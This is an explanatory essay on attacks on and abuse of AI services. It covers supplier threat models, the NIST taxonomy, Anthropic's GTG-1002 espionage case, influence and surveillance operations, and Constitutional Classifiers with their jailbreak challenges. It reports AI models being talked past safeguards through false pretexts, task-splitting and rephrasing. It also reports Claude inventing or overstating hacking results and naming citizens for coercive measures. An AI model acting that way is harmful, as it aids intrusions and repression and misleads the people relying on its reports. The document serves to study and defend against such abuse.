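# How AI services can be attacked or abused, and the uses a supplier should rule out

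## Two questions for the supplier of an AI service

An AI service is a model that runs on the computers of the supplier, the company that sells access to it. Customers reach it over the internet through an app or a programming interface (API). The supplier often knows little about the people using the service. Some may try to turn it against its owner or users, and others may use it for something it cannot do well enough or that nobody should do with it. So a supplier has to answer two questions. How could people attack or abuse the service, and which uses is it unsuitable for?

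In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed that AI suppliers publish a document called a FactSheet. It would be similar to a supplier's declaration of conformity, an often voluntary document in which manufacturers in many industries describe where a product came from and which tests it has passed. Most of the proposed questions concern purpose, accuracy, fairness and training data. The security section opens with the question "How could this service be attacked or abused?" Later questions in that section cover scenarios "for which the service is not suitable" and whether any procedure keeps customers from using the service in those scenarios.

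### Two invented suppliers

To show what answers might look like, the researchers made up two companies and filled in a sheet for each.

One supplier sells a fingerprint verification service. A lock maker's system sends the service a scanned print and an identification number, and the service compares the print with the one on file for that number. If they match, a door in a call centre opens. When asked about attacks, the company says many are possible and cites a review article. It has tested for a couple of them. The company says the service should be used only for access control, and never to investigate crimes or prosecute people, but it admits that "there are no procedures in place to prevent such usage."

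The other company, DataTrendly, sells lists of topics that are gaining attention on social media. It turns away subscribers who want to monitor hate speech or pornography. It also worries about customers who track anti-government movements, because a trending topic can lead back to the people posting about it. When it suspects such tracking, it blocks the related key phrases, though it concedes that customers can monitor phrases it has never discussed with them. Its answer about attacks is much weaker. DataTrendly considers itself in control of the traffic, and therefore secure, because users have to register and subscribe. But registration doesn't stop a subscriber with bad intentions, such as a customer who tracks protesters.

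One company can enforce its exclusions, at least partly, and the other cannot, in large part because the two suppliers see different things. DataTrendly receives the key phrases, which partly reveal the customer's purpose. The fingerprint company receives a print and a number, so it could not distinguish a police station's request from a door's. The IBM researchers accepted that a document cannot stop misuse, but thought it could form the basis of a service agreement. An agreement at least gives a supplier that discovers a breach grounds to cut off the customer.

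The form proposed in 2018 was for buyers, but IBM has since turned the idea into a record-keeping tool for use inside companies. *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, a post by IBM, announced a public website with a method and example sheets, and *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) describes how IBM's researchers had by then produced sheets for nearly two dozen models. At the end of that year, Dobrin (2020) announced that IBM would build the idea into its commercial software during 2021. IBM's *AI Factsheets* is now a component of a product called watsonx.governance, and IBM no longer supports it as a stand-alone tool. The component gathers facts about a model for the people inside a company who validate and approve it.

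Buyers today depend largely on what each supplier is willing to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how openly they document their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though the two averages are not quite comparable because the index had changed some of its criteria and added companies. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, Mistral by 37 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among the things companies disclosed least was how people use their models after release, which both of the FactSheet's questions concern.

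### Who is involved, and what counts as an attack

An AI service can involve four parties. The supplier runs the model. A customer holds an account with the supplier, often to build a product on the model. An end user uses the customer's product. An affected person is anyone who is harmed by the model's output or subject to a decision based on it, whether or not they use the service. In the fingerprint example, the lock maker is the customer and the call-centre worker is the end user. If the police misused the service, the suspect would be an affected person.

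An attack is an attempt to steal from the service or to make it behave in a way its supplier or customer did not intend. Abuse is the use of the service for a harmful purpose, and it need not involve an attack. For example, a swindler can ask a model for a polite fundraising letter and get one, because the request looks innocent and the model is doing what its supplier built it to do. A researcher who bypasses a safeguard to report the flaw has attacked the service but not abused it.

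A use can be unsuitable even without trickery or bad intent. For example, the invented fingerprint company notes that its service performs worse on children, so its locks would be unsuitable for a school, even one that bought them in good faith. A supplier can rule out such a use by forbidding it in its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do. The use then becomes an excluded use.

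### A threat model for a bank's assistant

A threat model is a list of who might do harm, what they want, what access they have and what they could do with it. Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose model and turns it into an assistant for its clients. The bank writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to account records and to the inbox where clients' messages arrive, and gives it tools to change an address, reset a PIN or move money. The bank is the supplier's customer, and the bank's clients are the end users. A short threat model might look like this:

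| Who | Aim | Access | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client of the bank | Help that the bank or the supplier forbids | The chat window | Loss of another client's money or data; injury to outsiders |
| A stranger | Private data, or an action in the stranger's favour | An email that the assistant will read | A client's data leaks or money moves |
| A thief with the bank's access key | Free use of the model, or forbidden use under the bank's name | The model itself, through the API | The bank's bill and reputation; whoever suffers from the output |
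| A rival AI company | A model with similar skills at a lower cost | Answers in large numbers | The supplier loses the advantage it paid for |
| The bank | Cheaper decisions on loans | Everything a paying customer has | Applicants lose loans they should have had |

The dishonest client may want help unrelated to banking, since the underlying model can do far more than answer questions about cards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. The client may instead want the assistant to misuse its banking tools. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) measures this risk in a simulated bank with 125 fictional users, 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools, where one model plays a dishonest caller and another serves as the assistant. Across 107 scenarios, the four assistants tested behaved securely in 49% to 65% of cases. The most common weaknesses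 involved money mules, who pass stolen money through their accounts, and first-party fraud, in which clients dispute payments that their own records support.

Many of the scenarios depend on what the caller said earlier. A transfer between two accounts with the same owner is routine, but it may be laundering if the caller has already let slip that the money is other people's wages. An assistant that checks only the latest request will approve it. The figures need careful interpretation because Pai and Xian ran each scenario only once and graded strictly. An assistant could also fail by passing the case to a human with the wrong explanation or by leaving an important action out of the log, so a failure does not always mean that money was stolen. Because the attacks were written by hand, the figures also do not show how often real callers try such things. The best assistant still failed more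 than a third of the time, which is a poor record for a system that can move money.

A stranger can attack an AI service without any account by using prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. The model can treat these words as orders because it receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text. A client's data can leak even if the client did nothing except receive a message.

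The thief, by contrast, has the bank's access key, a string of characters that identifies the bank's software to the supplier. Anyone who holds the key can send requests directly to the supplier. Those requests would normally bypass the bank's instructions, fraud checks and client records, because these are kept in the bank's own systems. The thief can therefore use a general-purpose model with only the safeguards the supplier applies. To the supplier, the requests appear to come from the bank, which is billed for them.

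The rival does not need the bank either, because it can open its own accounts, collect answers, and train another model on them (distillation). Nobody at the bank would notice, and no client would suffer directly. This threatens the supplier's business, but it could also threaten others if the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

In the remaining row, the bank itself does the harm. It pays its bills, and nobody has tricked the model or stolen anything, but a manager notices that the assistant already reads income statements and asks it to decide who gets a loan. A rejected applicant may never have used the assistant. This row is easy to forget because the supplier is trying to protect the bank in the other rows.

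### Where these threats fit in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST's page for the March 2025 edition lists corrections but no successor. The catalogue sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, among other things, and it separates predictive models, which label or score things, from generative models, which produce text or images. Four of its terms cover most of the ground:

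- Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it. Small changes to the image of a stop sign, for example, can make a vision system read it as a speed limit.
- Poisoning means tampering with a model or with the data it learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and within a day the company had to take it down.
- Privacy attacks extract information that should stay inside, such as training data, a client's records or details of the model itself.
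- Misuse enablement means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative model's output.

The client's use of a jailbreak falls under misuse enablement. A client who talks the assistant into a forbidden transfer commits what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, which covers any attack that makes the system serve the attacker's ends. The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, which appears under several attacker goals because it can leak data, corrupt an answer or disable the system.

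The rival's copying most closely resembles model extraction, which the catalogue lists under privacy because it uses "privacy" to cover a company's secrets as well as a person's. But the catalogue defines extraction as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers set during training), and a rival that trains its own model on the service's answers can imitate the behaviour without learning either.

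Evasion and poisoning are not in the table, but the bank should still consider them. Evasion threatens the separate model that the bank might use to flag suspicious payments. Poisoning is a danger if the bank retrains its assistant on conversations with clients, because a client can then write some of the training data. The invented fingerprint company similarly plans to train on its customers' scans.

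The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not cover the stolen key. They leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to older cybersecurity taxonomies, which is reasonable, since a thief can steal a key without knowing anything about machine learning. The taxonomy may well cover what the thief then does with the model. It does not cover the swindler's polite letter, because misuse enablement requires getting around a restriction, and there was none. It also excludes the bank's loan decisions, because it classifies attacks and those decisions involved no attacker.

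There is also a limit to how much security a supplier can promise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no one has mathematical proofs of security for the widely used machine-learning algorithms like those in parts of cryptography. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new technique may defeat them. If the fingerprint company reports that its service passed its attack tests, that is useful to know, but the result covers only the attacks the company tried. The catalogue also doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

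### Three grounds for calling a use unsuitable

One ground is that the model errs too often for the stakes. The invented fingerprint service has an equal error rate of 3.7%. That is, when the company sets it so that both kinds of mistake are equally common, it accepts 3.7% of wrong prints and rejects 3.7% of right ones. At a call-centre door this is a nuisance: the worker tries again or finds a guard. Now suppose the police take a print from a crime scene and run the service once for each of a million people on file. The expected number of false matches is about

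1,000,000 × 0.037 = 37,000.

A stricter setting would reduce false matches. On its test data, the service can avoid them altogether if it also rejects 12.4% of genuine prints, but that doesn't guarantee there would be none among a million strangers. The errors would also affect some groups more than others. The company knows that manual labourers get worse results, yet it checked for differences between groups only among its own staff and other office workers in the building. Better sensors and wider testing might lower the error rates, which would weaken or remove this particular objection.

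Other uses do harm even when the model works, so improving the model does not make them acceptable. If a government wants to find the people behind a protest movement, a more accurate trending-topics service makes matters worse for those people. The bank's loans may have the same problem, because an assistant could predict repayment quite well and still rely on things that a lender may not lawfully consider. In the United States, lenders must meet the fairness requirements of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however accurate their predictions are.

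Finally, the supplier may be unable to control what happens after the answer leaves its computers. The same use can be acceptable from one customer and unacceptable from another, depending on what each does with the answer. Suppose the supplier of the bank's model allows it to assist with loans on condition that a loan officer reviews each case. The supplier may see the application and the model's recommendation, but it cannot see whether the officer reads the file or simply approves the recommendation, or whether a rejected applicant has anyone to appeal to. Unless the supplier finds a way to check, it has to rely on what the bank tells it.

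## A spying campaign run through ordinary customer accounts

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, discovered that some of its customers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. They had told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic concluded that they belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who abuse AI). The main account of the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

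The group targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number.

### What the model did and what people did

The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. They built a framework that connected it to security-testing tools, most of them freely available. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the work among several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude also kept notes so the operators could resume a campaign after an interruption.

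People chose the targets and approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It infers this from the volume and pace of activity, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type.

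Claude's errors slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably small, since some of these errors are easy to catch. Operators can test a password by trying to log in, although a string of failed logins may alert the victim.

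### Why Claude went along with it

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to be doing authorized security testing. This was plausible because companies do hire people to break into their systems and report the holes. An honest tester and a spy may send the same request, and the model cannot tell from the conversation whether the system's owner has agreed. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, has similarly seen people pose as students to get past a model's safeguards. Some suppliers now vet customers before giving them access to models with strong hacking skills.

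The operators also split the work into small tasks. One copy of Claude might list the services on a network, another test whether some passwords worked, and another summarise a database. A system administrator could ask for any of these as part of routine work. Only the framework held the overall plan, so no copy of Claude had the wider context.

Suppliers run filters on individual exchanges, but these filters miss a campaign like this one, in which each exchange looked like routine technical work. A filter strict enough to stop the campaign would also block the administrators, who far outnumber the spies.

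Later cases were similar. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian operator who built tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less effective once he split the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown. A group in northern Yemen used the same method to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group later test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

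Splitting can also happen without anyone planning it. An app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who chatted with at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and according to Anthropic, no single one showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

### How a supplier finds such customers

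Anthropic eventually detected the GTG-1002 accounts through their sustained activity. A supplier can see from an account's whole record how fast requests arrive, how long the activity lasts and whether the same instructions recur. Anthropic also noticed a large gap between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, which it took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

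Weak signals become useful in combination, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a spy, and a certain pattern of use is 20 times as common among spies as among other customers. An account with that pattern still has only about a 1 in 500 chance of belonging to a spy. Now suppose an account shows three such patterns, each independent of the others. The odds that it belongs to a spy are about

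(1 / 10,000) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 0.8,

which is a probability of about 44%. (Real signals overlap, so three of them would count for less.) A supplier can't ignore an account like that, but it also shouldn't ban the customer automatically, because it would be wrong more than half the time. So a person has to investigate.

Investigators look for links between accounts, since one operator often has many. In Bangladesh, a single person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. Two groups of Chinese police and security users shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. Some users reveal their own identities. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who had registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

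The GTG-1002 investigation took ten days, and investigators used Claude itself to go through the data. They banned accounts as they identified them. The first ban may warn the rest of the group, but waiting until they had identified the whole network would have left the victims exposed for longer.

Anthropic also notified affected organisations and the authorities. The notifications may have mattered more than the bans to organisations the group had already entered, because closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

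Banned customers also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it, but the operator had access again within days. Anthropic therefore tries to turn a banned customer's habits into a detection rule, so it can recognise the same person under a new name.

### Doubts about the 2025 report

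Outsiders could check very little of the GTG-1002 story. The report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, the network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to recognise the attacker. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, mentions researchers who urged caution because so little had been independently validated. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, includes the campaign but attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group, a weaker claim than Anthropic's.

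The figure of 80 to 90 percent is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. If it counted requests, the share would overstate the model's contribution, because software sends many small requests. Ten minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning. People also had to build the framework.

Anthropic also has an interest in the story, because it sells the model whose abilities the report describes, and the report ends by advising security teams to try AI for defence. A dramatic story promotes both the product and the company's vigilance. But some of the details are unflattering, since spies fooled the model with a false job description and Anthropic volunteered that Claude had invented some of its results.

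Later evidence answers part of the criticism. For many of its 2026 cases, Anthropic did publish indicators such as domains and network addresses, and it notes that Microsoft had described one Russian group's method in July. Google has also seen attackers automate their work. In one case reported by CyberInsider, a criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. Google's findings draw partly on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, so some of the evidence comes from the victims' side. This evidence makes a largely automated campaign in 2025 easier to believe, but it does not confirm the percentage or that the Chinese state was behind GTG-1002.

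### Hacking since then

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. Of those accounts, 67.3% had used AI to make malware or other offensive tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, work on biological and conventional weapons, and the mass copying of Claude's answers. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation instead of only giving advice. One Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. But a French-speaking activist working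 alone also broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics over a month, using stolen access keys. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a good guide to who is behind it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes a similar shift, with attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work on their own. Google responded much as Anthropic did. According to SecurityBrief, it disabled accounts and other assets in several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

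### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert attempt to shape what people believe, usually by hiding who is speaking. Anthropic describes nine and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six. Four of them show the range:

| Operator | What Claude helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
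| One person in Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 posts, written to look like spontaneous public opinion | One |
| An advertising agency in France | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for some 70 invented news sites | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, meant for livestreams to rural viewers | Three |
| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station, staff contracts and forged government documents | Four |

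The French agency produced an enormous amount of text and reached almost nobody, while the radio station already had listeners. This fits Anthropic's finding that, across the nine cases, most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement and the widest reach came through state media. A model reduces the work of writing propaganda, but its operators still need a way to reach readers.

The two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) got around this problem by using real people and real newspapers. In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre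 published seems to have been the researchers' own work rather than AI text. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

The second operation came from Iran. Its operators invented seven Western journalists (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026) and placed nearly 100 articles in real media outlets under their names, using ChatGPT to edit and pitch the articles.

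Some influence operations join a real public debate. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One produced comments and images claiming that data centres for AI were raising families' electricity bills. A reader could not have told from such a comment whether it came from a worried neighbour or an operation abroad, but OpenAI could see the accounts writing it.

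### Surveillance

Anthropic describes surveillance cases from China, Iran and Mali, among others. In many of them, a few people using an AI model did work that used to take a team.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of an engineering staff. He built a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. An analyst can enter a phone number and receive a dossier on its owner. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned him, but the finished platform runs on local computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

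Two Iranian units used 16 accounts to work on tools for a shared system of files on individuals. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It also used Claude to analyse 155,216 Twitter posts and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused when the units asked openly for profiles or propaganda, but Anthropic admits its safeguards let through many requests to build the surveillance software itself. A request for a browser extension that collects users' identities can look like ordinary programming work.

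Refusals did not always hold, either. A user linked to Chinese policing asked Claude to process a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

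### What the reports cannot show

Suppliers can count only the abuse they catch. If Anthropic bans more accounts next year, nobody could tell from the number of bans alone whether attackers had become busier or its investigators had become better. A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models apart from one case of copying. Perhaps the stronger safeguards kept attackers away, but some misuse may have escaped notice.

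Anthropic chose to publish the most notable and novel cases of abuse it caught, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like. Some investigations began with luck or outside help. A group that tracks Russian mercenaries supplied the tip about the Central African radio station, and OpenAI supplied the one about Kenya.

Each supplier also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, as the dating-app studio did. Some customers have arrangements under which nobody keeps their conversations, so investigators can't search them for patterns. The resale platform for scientists used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

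Suppliers know least about what happens after the text leaves their computers. They often depend on public traces or the operators' own claims to judge an operation's effects. The people behind one election-manipulation platform in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. The Russian operators in Latin America were writing to a superior, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

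The count of 832 bans and the case studies also leave out how many honest customers lost their accounts by mistake. Real security testers send many of the same requests as GTG-1002 did, so they could be mistaken for attackers.

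## Filters against questions about weapons, and attempts to get past them

Banning a customer does little good if the model has already given a harmful answer. Suppliers therefore try to block harmful answers on a few subjects, especially chemical and biological weapons. They train the model to refuse, and some add classifiers, separate models that label questions or answers as harmful or harmless. Attackers try to get past both with jailbreaks.

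### Why refusal training is not enough

A supplier trains a model to refuse by giving it examples of dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them. The model then tends to decline requests that resemble those examples, so an attacker looks for a different form of the same request. Anthropic's researchers tried to fix this by training a model on attacks that had worked, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improvement did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

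The main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. A method that unlocks only one answer is of limited use to a beginner trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need many correct answers in a row and could not easily tell a wrong one from a right one.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each step of a process succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If a filter leaves the attacker with full answers to 60% of the questions and half-detailed answers to the rest, the chance of success at each step is

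0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

If the chance of success at each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing a 50-step process falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. The real drop would probably be smaller, because someone who noticed a failed step could ask again. Still, this is why a filter that lets some answers through can be useful.

### How the filter is made

The method begins with written rules, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. Their rules on chemical weapons forbid help with obtaining, making or delivering the most strictly controlled chemicals. A second list says what to allow, such as school chemistry, household products and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because this filter covers only chemical weapons and other safeguards have to deal with the rest. Classifiers that the researchers trained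 without examples from this second list were much worse at catching attacks.

Next, a version of Claude without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. Other models rephrase and translate them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. This lets the researchers train a filter without first collecting thousands of real questions about weapons. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

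They use the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the question. The output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the main model writes it, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. It has to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful, since it can't take back text the user has already seen. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, it stopped the answer too late in roughly 1.2% of cases.

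The threshold also determines how many innocent users lose their answers. A low threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests.

### Attacks on the prototype and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Over two months they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got all ten questions answered, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. One attack seemed to succeed until investigators traced the result to a software error that let a little text through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

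The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is too strict for commercial use, so the test didn't show whether a usable filter would resist attempts to get past it.

The researchers then built a more permissive version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The researchers had removed weak attacks by keeping only those that succeeded against a model without refusal training, so the 86% does not show that most jailbreaks work.

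The new version used 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. But in a set of real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test.

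In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and the 339 who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

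The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a poison would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could update them after noticing an attack. Still, the public found within a week what the invited group had not found in two months against the stricter prototype.

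### Rare requests and false alarms

Some invented numbers show why false alarms are such a problem. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 seeks forbidden help. That makes 100 harmful requests. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop

100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful requests, and

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

The filter allows 99.9% of harmless requests, yet more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Halving the false alarms would let about 5,000 more harmless requests through each day, whereas catching every harmful request would stop only five more.

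A supplier might accept blocking a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one it stops if the subject is nerve gas, because a single harmful request that gets through could lead to many deaths. That ratio would be hard to justify for fake product reviews. Filtering more subjects also blocks more harmless requests. Twenty filters like this one, each making mistakes on different requests, would block about 200,000 harmless requests a day, or 2% of all traffic. Suppliers therefore reserve their strictest filters for a few subjects.

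Cost is another difficulty. A strong classifier is expensive to run on 10 million requests, so a supplier can put a cheap check in front of it. If the cheap check sends 5% of the traffic on to the strong classifier, the strong classifier has to examine only 500,000 requests. No user loses an answer because of the cheap check alone, so it can raise many false alarms. Misses are more serious, because the second stage never examines what the first lets through. If the cheap check flags 98% of harmful requests and the strong classifier recognises 97% of those, together they catch

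0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 95%.

That figure is for a single attempt. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. But an account that triggers the filter a dozen times leaves a record, so suppliers combine filters with the kind of account-wide monitoring that exposed GTG-1002.

### A cheaper successor

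Anthropic's next version uses this two-stage design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the older filter was vulnerable because it judged questions and answers separately, and some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. The new filter was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation, so they looked for a first stage that needed little.

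The first stage in the final design is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing. It adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier also examines the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

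Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
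| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7%. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall.

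How much false alarms fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate in the 2025 study. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older filter for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The evidence for greater security is also weaker than it may appear from the table. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the rate found for the two-stage design without a probe, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 1.7 flaws, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even at the older filter's rate, the expected number would be only 3.7. A bounty programme also may not attract the best attackers. Experts working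 outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that the older filter missed and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The size of the drop depended on the attack, so someone may find one that does less damage to the answers.

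### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has attacked the safeguards of several suppliers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but that some models were taking longer to break. The expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

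*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Seven hours is still only one working day, though it gives a supplier some time to notice the attempts. An amateur would presumably need longer than an AISI expert to find a jailbreak, but once an expert has found one, anyone else may be able to copy it in a minute.

Protection also varies by subject. Davies reports that it took about 5 hours of work to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful content. We would expect this gap if suppliers concentrate their strongest defences on a few dangers. A good result for biology therefore does not show that a model is hard to jailbreak in general.

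In Davies's figures, a model's general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks, so he credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards. Models that anyone can download were also about 15 times easier to jailbreak than those that suppliers keep on their own computers. An attacker who meets a strong filter may therefore switch to a downloadable model, if it is capable enough for the task.

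### Wider filters for a stronger model

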